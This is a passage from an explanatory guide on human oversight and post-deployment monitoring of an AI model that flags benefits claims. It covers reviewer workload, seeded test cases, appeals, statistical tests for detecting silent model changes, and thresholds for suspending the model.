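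| Time and competence | She has decided benefits claims before, and rotates between flagged claims and ordinary ones | More officers to train, and slower work after each switch |
| No incentive to agree | Confirming and overturning a flag take the same number of steps, and both need a written reason | About 360 hours, at two minutes a claim |

The three figures add up to about 1,800 hours, slightly more than one officer's working year. If the agency can't spare that much time, it should start with the written reasons, because they take the least time and it will need them anyway when it writes to claimants.

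A flag from the model should change nothing until an officer has confirmed it, because back-payment can't undo all the harm of a stopped benefit.

She also needs to see the inputs the model received. Suppose a scanner misreads an income of 1,400 as 14,000. The paper file looks fine, so an officer who sees only the file may assume the model noticed something she missed. If she can see the number the model used, she can spot the mistake. Sterz and colleagues note that the list in Article 14 doesn't mention a system's inputs.

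Independent judgement is hard to arrange because officers working through a queue of flagged claims know that the model flagged every one. To hide this, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims, but the 785 in its yearly sample would make up only 7% of the queue. Raising their share to half would take nearly 10,000 more reviews, or about 5,000 hours. Hiding only the score and the model's reasons would take much less work. The agency can also tell officers that 63% of the flags in its test were wrong, so that they don't start by assuming the model is right.

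Rotation helps because attention fades when work is dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to job design and recommends giving reviewers stimulating work and some autonomy. Officers who also decide ordinary claims practice the whole task, which may slow the loss of skill.

### Cigna and the Home Office

Reviewers with the formal power to change an outcome may spend almost no time on each case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described a system at the US health insurer Cigna. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the insurer would pay for, and company doctors signed off on refusals in batches. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2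 seconds on each.

That is about 100 hours of reviewing in total. At 30 minutes each, the same requests would have taken 150,000 hours. ProPublica described the software as following a fairly simple matching rule, so a more interpretable model wouldn't have helped.

Cigna disputes the report, saying the software speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let some of their claims go ahead. The ruling came before any trial, so it doesn't establish whether ProPublica's account is accurate.

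The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends action in immigration cases. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, which The Guardian covered in November 2024, indicate that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but don't have to explain why they accept one. The Home Office says officials review every recommendation. The reported design makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it, though that alone doesn't show that officials accepted bad advice.

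Sterz and colleagues warn about the same incentive. If people have to file a report whenever they override a system, they may let an output stand because they doubt they can justify the override. It is better for the agency to require a reason for either decision than for neither, because otherwise it would have no record of why officers decided as they did. An officer who confirms a flag names the document that shows the claimant is ineligible, and one who overturns a flag says what she checked and why it doesn't make the claimant ineligible. Some officers will start pasting in the same sentence, so a colleague should compare a few reasons with the files each month.

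Savings targets can undermine these measures, because an officer whose manager counts the money saved by refusals has a reason to confirm doubtful flags, however the form is designed. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of problem a role conflict. Their example is a hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and correct the software's unfairness. The agency should not set savings targets for the people who review flags.

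### How many minutes each claim gets

At 30 minutes each, 10,750 flagged claims take 5,375 hours a year. An officer who works 1,700 hours has perhaps 1,500 for cases after training and meetings, so the agency needs 3.6 officers for this work alone. A hiring freeze might leave it with two:

2 × 1,500 × 60 ÷ 10,750 = 16.7 minutes a claim

| Officers | Minutes for each flagged claim | Claims they could review at 30 minutes |
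| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16.7 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 33.5 | All 10,750 |

With two officers, the agency can rush every review or do 6,000 properly and leave 4,750 flags unread. The second option is usually better for a benefits agency, if unread flags lapse after a few weeks and the claims are paid. About 1,770 ineligible claims will then get through, which costs the public money but doesn't leave anyone without income, whereas rushed officers may refuse people who are eligible. Managers will still be tempted to rush, because the records would then show that a person reviewed every flag.

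### When the output outgrows the reviewers

Software development shows what can happen when a reviewing team doesn't grow with its workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

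The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that got each kind of review also shifted:

| Kind of review | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
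| Automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the additional reviews were therefore approvals that left no record of what she had checked. The company's headline measure, completed changes per engineer, reflected the speedup but not the smaller share of reviews with comments.

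He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed. This is mildly reassuring, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and problems that make code hard to maintain can take years to appear. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and have no comments on it. The study covered a single company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending for the tools.

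He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance what may go through without human review. For the agency, this means agreeing on a maximum number of flags. If the vendor lowered the cut-off score and flags doubled to 21,500, two officers would have 8.4 minutes per flag.

### Testing officers with seeded cases

The agency can measure how many errors its officers catch by placing cases with known answers, called seeded cases, among real ones. It already has suitable cases from its test on 1,000 claims, which produced 135 wrong flags and 80 right ones. The agency draws 60 of the wrong flags at random, changes the names, dates and reference numbers, and adds them to the queue over several months. Each goes to an officer who hasn't seen it before, and the software holds back the officer's decision so that no real claimant gets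 a letter. Officers should know that seeded cases exist, but not which ones.

The agency should decide beforehand what catch rate it will accept. Suppose that its two officers, working at 16.7 minutes a claim, overturn 39 of the 60 wrong flags. That is 65%, with a 95% interval of 52.4% to 75.8%. Applied to a year's 6,750 wrong flags:

eligible claimants refused = 6,750 × (1 − 0.65) ≈ 2,360

The interval for this figure is about 1,630 to 3,220. At the central estimate, the agency would refuse about 45 eligible people a week after an officer had looked at their files.

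The agency should also seed correct flags, because an officer who overturned every flag would catch all 60 wrong ones. If officers confirm 54 of 60 correct flags (90%), the agency will still pay about 400 of the 4,000 ineligible claims flagged each year.

All this assumes that the seeded cases resemble real ones. Drawing them at random from the test helps, because a manager who picked "good examples" would probably choose obvious errors and overstate the catch rate. If officers recognise a seeded case from an out-of-date form, or work harder because they know about the test, the true catch rate is lower than 65%.

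The agency can use the same method to compare remedies. If it repeated the test with fresh cases and 30 minutes for each claim, and officers caught 51 of 60 (85%), wrong refusals would fall to about 1,010 a year. The extra 2,375 hours would spare about 1,350 people a wrong refusal, or less than two hours per person.

Alternatively, a second officer could check every flag that the first one confirms. At 16.7 minutes each, this would take about 1,660 hours. It would reduce wrong refusals to about 830 if the second officer also caught 65% of the wrong flags and the two made mistakes independently. The number would be higher if they tend to make the same mistakes, so the agency should run seeded cases through both reviews before relying on the second check. If neither remedy reduces wrong refusals to a number the agency can defend, it needs a better model.

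### Why the override rate shows little

It is tempting to skip the seeded cases and count how often officers overturn flags, since the software already records it. But very different reviewers can have the same override rate:

| Officers | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | Override rate | Eligible claimants refused | Ineligible claims paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agency's, judging by the seeded cases | 65% | 10% | 44.5% | 2,360 | 400 |
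| Officers who guess | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 3,740 | 1,780 |
| Officers who make no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 62.8% | 0 | 0 |

A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the agency's officers from people who decide at random. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous, since the rate would fall if the vendor improved the model or if the officers got tired.

A very low overturn rate does indicate a problem if the agency knows roughly how many flags are wrong. If officers overturned only 10% of flags, they would clear 1,075 claims. Even if all of those flags were wrong, another 5,675 wrong flags would remain in place.

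A low override rate can also have legal consequences. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's early advice. Organisations should look for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The regulator also said reviewers should feel confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system. But if an agency set a minimum override rate, officers would overturn sound flags to meet it.

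### Appeals as a second check

Some of the 2,360 people will appeal. An appeal can correct errors that both the officer and the model made, because the claimant knows things that aren't in the file. M-25-21 requires US agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, without placing unnecessary burdens on people.

How much this helps depends mostly on how many people use it. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal the refusals its software produced. If 80% of the agency's wrongly refused claimants who appeal win their case:

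| Share who appeal | Appeals | Refusals corrected | Still wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 120 | 90 | 2,270 |
| 30% | 710 | 570 | 1,800 |
| 60% | 1,420 | 1,130 | 1,230 |

The people who don't appeal may be the ones who most need the money. Someone with no fixed address may never receive the letter, and someone who is seriously ill may not have the energy to appeal. Others don't know what to dispute. According to IO+, the Dutch regulator found that Uber hadn't adequately told drivers that decisions were automated, so they couldn't contest them properly. Canada's directive requires a plain-language explanation whenever a department denies a benefit at the higher impact levels, including the main factors behind the decision and the system's role in it. The agency should include the same kind of explanation and an appeal form with each denial letter.

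A different officer should hear the appeal and read the file before she reads the first officer's reasons. Otherwise, she is likely to look for grounds to support the refusal. If the agency keeps paying claimants while they wait, an eligible person won't lose her home because of a slow appeal, though the agency will have to recover some money from people whose appeals fail.

Appeals also give the agency real examples of errors its review missed, which it can turn into new seeded cases. But a small number of appeals doesn't show that the review works, because people the agency wrongly paid have no reason to appeal, and many it wrongly refused give up. The agency should therefore have experienced officers read in full a random sample of 200 refusals that nobody appealed, which would take about 400 hours. If far more of these refusals are wrong than the seeded cases implied, the seeded cases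 were easier than real claims.

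## Monitoring the model after deployment

Seeded cases and the test on 1,000 claims measure the benefits agency's system at one moment. Later the vendor may change the model, different claims may arrive, or officers may start to work differently. These problems have different remedies, so the agency needs a separate signal for each:

| What changes | Example | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor's model | The vendor moves the summariser to a cheaper base model | Answers to a fixed set of questions |
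| The cases | The law changes, or more self-employed people apply | The mix of incoming claims; errors in the random sample of unflagged claims |
| The people | Officers get used to confirming flags | The share of seeded errors that they catch |

The override rate that the agency's software already records isn't enough to separate these causes.

### A change that made a product worse

A vendor can make its product worse without touching the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in March and April 2026:

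| Date | Change | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 4 | Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Users found it less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful | April 10 |
| April 16 | A built-in instruction to keep answers short | One evaluation later showed a 3% drop | April 20 |

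A message in the product had explained the first change, so only some of this was unannounced. But users noticed the problems before the company could reproduce them, and the April instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing.

The changes didn't affect requests sent directly through Anthropic's API, so a customer who ran its checks that way would have found nothing wrong. The agency should run its checks through the same product and settings that caseworkers use. It should also leave some sessions idle for more than an hour, because the March 26 bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle that long.

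Some faults affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025. It sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31. In a test of 400 questions, about three would have gone to the wrong servers at first, and 64 in that hour. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so one office could have had many bad answers while the agency's test account had none. Running the test from several accounts and at different times of day makes it less likely to miss such a fault.

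### A fixed private test set

The agency can easily detect a silent update to the flagging model by resubmitting the same 400 old claims every week. A network of this kind should return the same score for the same input, apart from rounding, so any other difference means something has changed.

The summariser's answers vary from one run to the next, so the agency needs statistics. Suppose it has 400 narrow questions about old files, such as "When did the claimant stop work?", with answers that officers have established. The summariser got 340 right when the agency accepted it, and gets 316 right this week:

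| | Right this week | Wrong this week | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right at acceptance | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Wrong at acceptance | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| Total | 316 | 84 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 56 answers that changed:

McNemar's statistic = (newly wrong − newly right)² ÷ (newly wrong + newly right) = (40 − 16)² ÷ 56 = 10.3

Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 9.6). If the summariser had not changed, an answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and an imbalance this large would occur with a probability (p) of about 0.001.

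Asking the same questions each time makes the test more sensitive. With 400 different questions in each round, the same two scores would give a p-value of about 0.03. The number of changed answers also matters. If 100 answers had changed from right to wrong and 76 from wrong to right, the score would still have fallen by 24, but the p-value would be about 0.07.

A set of 400 questions can still miss smaller changes. If the summariser's true accuracy fell by 3 percentage points and a similar number of answers changed, a single test at the 5% level would miss the fall nearly two-thirds of the time. The agency must also keep the questions private, like its other test cases.

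### Comparing the distribution of outputs

An agency can detect a change without knowing any right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a service, and as many from a reference. The reference can be the published weights of an open model, or the same service at an earlier date. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, and calculate:

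distance = average match between two reference answers + average match between two new answers − 2 × average match between a reference answer and a new one

Suppose two old summaries of a file match at 30% of positions on average, two new ones at 34%, and an old and a new one at 24%. The distance between the old and new summaries is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.24, or 0.16. It would be close to zero if the summariser hadn't changed. To test whether 0.16 could be due to chance, software shuffles the old and new summaries many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least that far apart.

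In simulations, the test detected changes to a model, such as storing its weights less precisely to save money, with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial endpoints that each offered one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The distribution of outputs from 11 endpoints differed from that of the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have. Each test cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the team says it shared nothing with the providers before publication.

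A different distribution doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between distributions correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy. If this test raises an alarm, the agency should run its 400 questions.

### Later audits

Newer methods cost much less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request one token of output and record the probabilities that the service returns for the most likely tokens. Checking every hour this way costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned probabilities.

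Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model from its output alone. They search for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked whether the outputs from unofficial resellers matched those of the models they claimed to sell.

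| Audit | Endpoints | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31, against published weights | 11 differed |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 189, hourly for over four months | 29 had suspected changes, 37 in all |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 53, daily for 23 days | 8 changed |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 24, at three unofficial resellers | 11 failed the identity check |

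None of these is a good estimate of the agency's own risk. The resellers evade the developers' regional restrictions, so a public body is unlikely to buy from them. But their customers had reason to worry, because Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly through the resellers, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service.

The 2025 audit recorded a little under one suspected change per endpoint per year, but it had no independent record of what the providers had done. The providers Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Customers could have learned of one of the eight changes in the 2026 audit from Together AI's public log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

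The simplest method for an agency may be to ask the model repeatedly to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the answers can reveal a different model. An audit takes 250 requests and cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced in the paper. A changed built-in instruction can also trigger an alert, even if the model is the same. This is useful to the agency because a new instruction can make summaries worse.

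### When the cases change

None of these tests can detect distribution shift, because they keep the inputs fixed. To notice it, the agency can compare the mix of incoming claims with the mix in its original test. A common measure is the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose private renters rise from 40% to 50% of claimants, social tenants fall from 40% to 35%, and owners fall from 20% to 15%. The index is 0.022 + 0.007 + 0.014, or about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a small shift and anything above 0.25 is a large one.

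Inputs can shift without making the model less accurate. If a publicity campaign brings in thousands of young renters and the model handles them well, the index jumps but accuracy stays the same. It is more dangerous when the model becomes less accurate and the index doesn't change. If parliament lowers the savings limit, the same people may send in the same forms, so the index stays at zero while the model wrongly passes everyone whose savings fall between the new limit and the old one. The agency should therefore run a new test whenever the law changes, regardless of the index.

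Outcome monitoring measures the harm directly. The agency's random 2% sample of unflagged claims gives officers about 196 to read in full each quarter, and they should find about 5 ineligible ones. If the number of ineligible claims the model missed doubled, they would find about 10. An alarm set to go off at 10 or more would detect the doubling in a given quarter about 54% of the time, and would go off by chance in about 3% of normal quarters. The input index is worth having as well because it can react within days.

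### When the officers change

Officers caught 39 of 60 seeded errors (65%) in the first test. Suppose they catch 30 of 60 (50%) a year later. If that reflects a real decline, they go from wrongly refusing about 2,360 eligible claimants a year to refusing 3,375. But with 60 cases in each test, a gap this large would occur by luck about one time in ten even if their true catch rate had not changed. With 120 cases in each test, the same gap would occur by luck about one time in 50.

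Each round needs fresh cases that are about as hard as the old ones. To check this, the agency should mix in some original cases that no current officer has seen. If officers do as well as before on the original cases but worse on the new ones, the new cases are probably harder.

### Why weekly tests give false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent weekly tests:

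chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

False alarms increase with the number of checks. The 2025 audit covered about 43 endpoint-years of hourly checks, or roughly 375,000 checks. Testing each at the 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead required a jump to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and to meet a minimum size.

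The agency should test at the 1% level each week and confirm any alarm at the 5% level on another 400 questions kept in reserve. If the tests are independent, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is about 52 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 2.6% a year. This is better than dividing 5% by 52 and reacting only to a p below about 0.00096, because the agency would then ignore the fall from 340 to 316, which has a p of 0.0013. The agency should average several runs at acceptance for its baseline, since one lucky run would make every later week look worse.

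### A test that allows continuous checking

Officers read about 15 sampled claims a week, and managers will want to check the running total. An ordinary statistical test becomes misleading if someone checks it after every claim and stops at the first bad result. Other tests remain valid when checked this way, including one that works like a running bet that the model has got worse.

Suppose the agency will tolerate up to 3% ineligible claims among those the model leaves unflagged, and wants to know if the share reaches 6%. It starts with a score of W = 1. Each time officers find an ineligible claim, it multiplies W by 0.06 ÷ 0.03, or 2. Each time they find an eligible one, it multiplies W by 0.94 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.969. After k ineligible and m eligible claims:

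W = 2ᵏ × 0.969ᵐ

If the true share is 3% or less, W doesn't grow on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that W will ever reach 1/α to at most α. With α at 5%, the alarm goes off at 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however often anyone looks. If the true share has risen to 6%, the score might develop like this:

| Claims read | Ineligible | W |
| --- | --- | --- |
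| 100 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 12 | 11 |
| 250 | 15 | 20.4 |

Reading 250 claims takes nearly 17 weeks, so the agency may want to sample claims faster. It can increase the sampling rate partway through, for instance when W reaches 5, and the guarantee still holds.

A long run of good results makes the test slow to react. If officers found only 5 ineligible claims in the first 200, W would be about 0.07 and would need far more bad results to reach 20. The agency can restart W at 1 every year and accept a false alarm risk of up to 5% each year. It could also use a CUSUM chart, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring for language models. This chart restarts whenever the score drops below its starting value, so it reacts faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes.

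### Monitoring duties in SR 26-2 and M-25-21

US guidance for banks and US rules for federal agencies both call for monitoring, but they differ on what to watch:

| | SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | M-25-21 (Executive Office of the President) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | Guidance for banks | Binding on federal agencies for high-impact AI |
| Changes to look for | Products, exposures, activities, clients, data and markets | The AI system itself, its context of use and its data |
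| How often | Depends on the model, new data and how much the bank relies on it | Periodically, with no set interval |
| People who use the model | No duty to test them | Periodic training and assessment |
| If the model does badly | Consider adjusting or rebuilding it | Mitigate the problem, and stop the use if that isn't possible |

M-25-21 suits a vendor-trained model better than SR 26-2 does, because it explicitly covers changes to the system after deployment. For models other than generative AI, SR 26-2 is stronger on outcomes, because it calls for banks to compare a vendor model's outputs with what later happened. Neither sets an error rate at which a deployer must stop using a model, so the deployer has to choose one.

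### Thresholds and suspension

The agency should fix its thresholds before the first result comes in, for the same reason that it fixed its pass marks before the original test. They might be:

| Signal | Investigate | Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summariser's 400 questions | Fall significant at the 1% level: run the reserve questions | Reserve questions confirm it: caseworkers go back to reading files |
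| Flagging model's 400 claims | Any score changes: ask the vendor why | No explanation within two working days: suspend the model |
| Random sample | W reaches 5: double the sample | W reaches 20: suspend the model |
| 60 seeded errors | Officers catch 35 or fewer: check how much time they have | Officers catch 32 or fewer: a second officer checks every confirmed flag |

One named official, with a deputy, should have the power to suspend the model on the day a problem is found, without anyone else's approval. This official should not be the manager who bought the model. Restarting the model should require new test results and a more senior official's signature.

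The agency can calculate in advance how many more ineligible claims would go unreviewed if it suspended the model. Without the model's flags, officers could spend their 7,000 hours a year on randomly chosen claims at 30 minutes each. They would review 14,000 of the 50,000 claims, and so see about 28% of the ineligible ones instead of 80%. About 220 more ineligible claims would go through unreviewed each month. The agency can reduce this number by returning to the last version it tested, if the contract allows, or by sorting claims with the simple points score that its analysts fitted before the purchase. It should rehearse the switch once a year, because a manual procedure that nobody has used since the model was introduced may not work.

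### Correcting past decisions

People harmed by a model's errors still need a remedy after the agency suspends it. The agency's logs should show which version produced each output and when. If the model passes the fixed test one Monday and fails it the next, the change probably happened during that week. An average week has about 207 flags, and at their usual rate officers will have confirmed about 115 of them. Reading those 115 refusals in full takes about 230 hours. If the agency tested only once a quarter, it would have 13 times as many to read.

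The weekly test may also have missed the start of the problem. Anthropic's routing error, for example, began 26 days before its worst hour. The agency should therefore read a random sample of refusals from earlier weeks, going back until the error rate looks normal.

Officers who didn't make the original decisions should do the reading. When they find a wrong refusal, the agency should restore the payment and write to the claimant without waiting for an appeal. It should also correct the record so that the error stays out of later training and test data.

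### When to repeat the full validation

A full test of 1,000 claims takes at least 2,000 hours of officers' time, so the agency can't repeat it after every small update. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan in advance how they will reassess a system after a significant modification, which can include a change in how or where they use it. The benefits agency could divide changes like this:

| Change | What to repeat |
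| --- | --- |
| Security fix or faster servers | The fixed test |
| New built-in instructions or filters in the summariser | The fixed test, and officers' reading of 250 new summaries |
| New cut-off score for flags | Sensitivity and specificity on fresh claims, and the estimate of officers' workload |
| Retrained model or new base model | Full validation |
| New benefit, new law or new use of the output | Full validation on the new kind of case |
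| Unexplained change in the fixed test | Full validation, unless the vendor restores the old version |

The agency shouldn't rely on the vendor's description of a change to decide which row applies. If a "security fix" alters the flags on 30 of the 400 fixed claims, the agency should treat the updated model as a new one.

Sometimes the old version becomes unavailable before the agency has finished testing the new one. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. The agency could use the new version's flags only to put claims in a queue, and continue payments until the test is finished.
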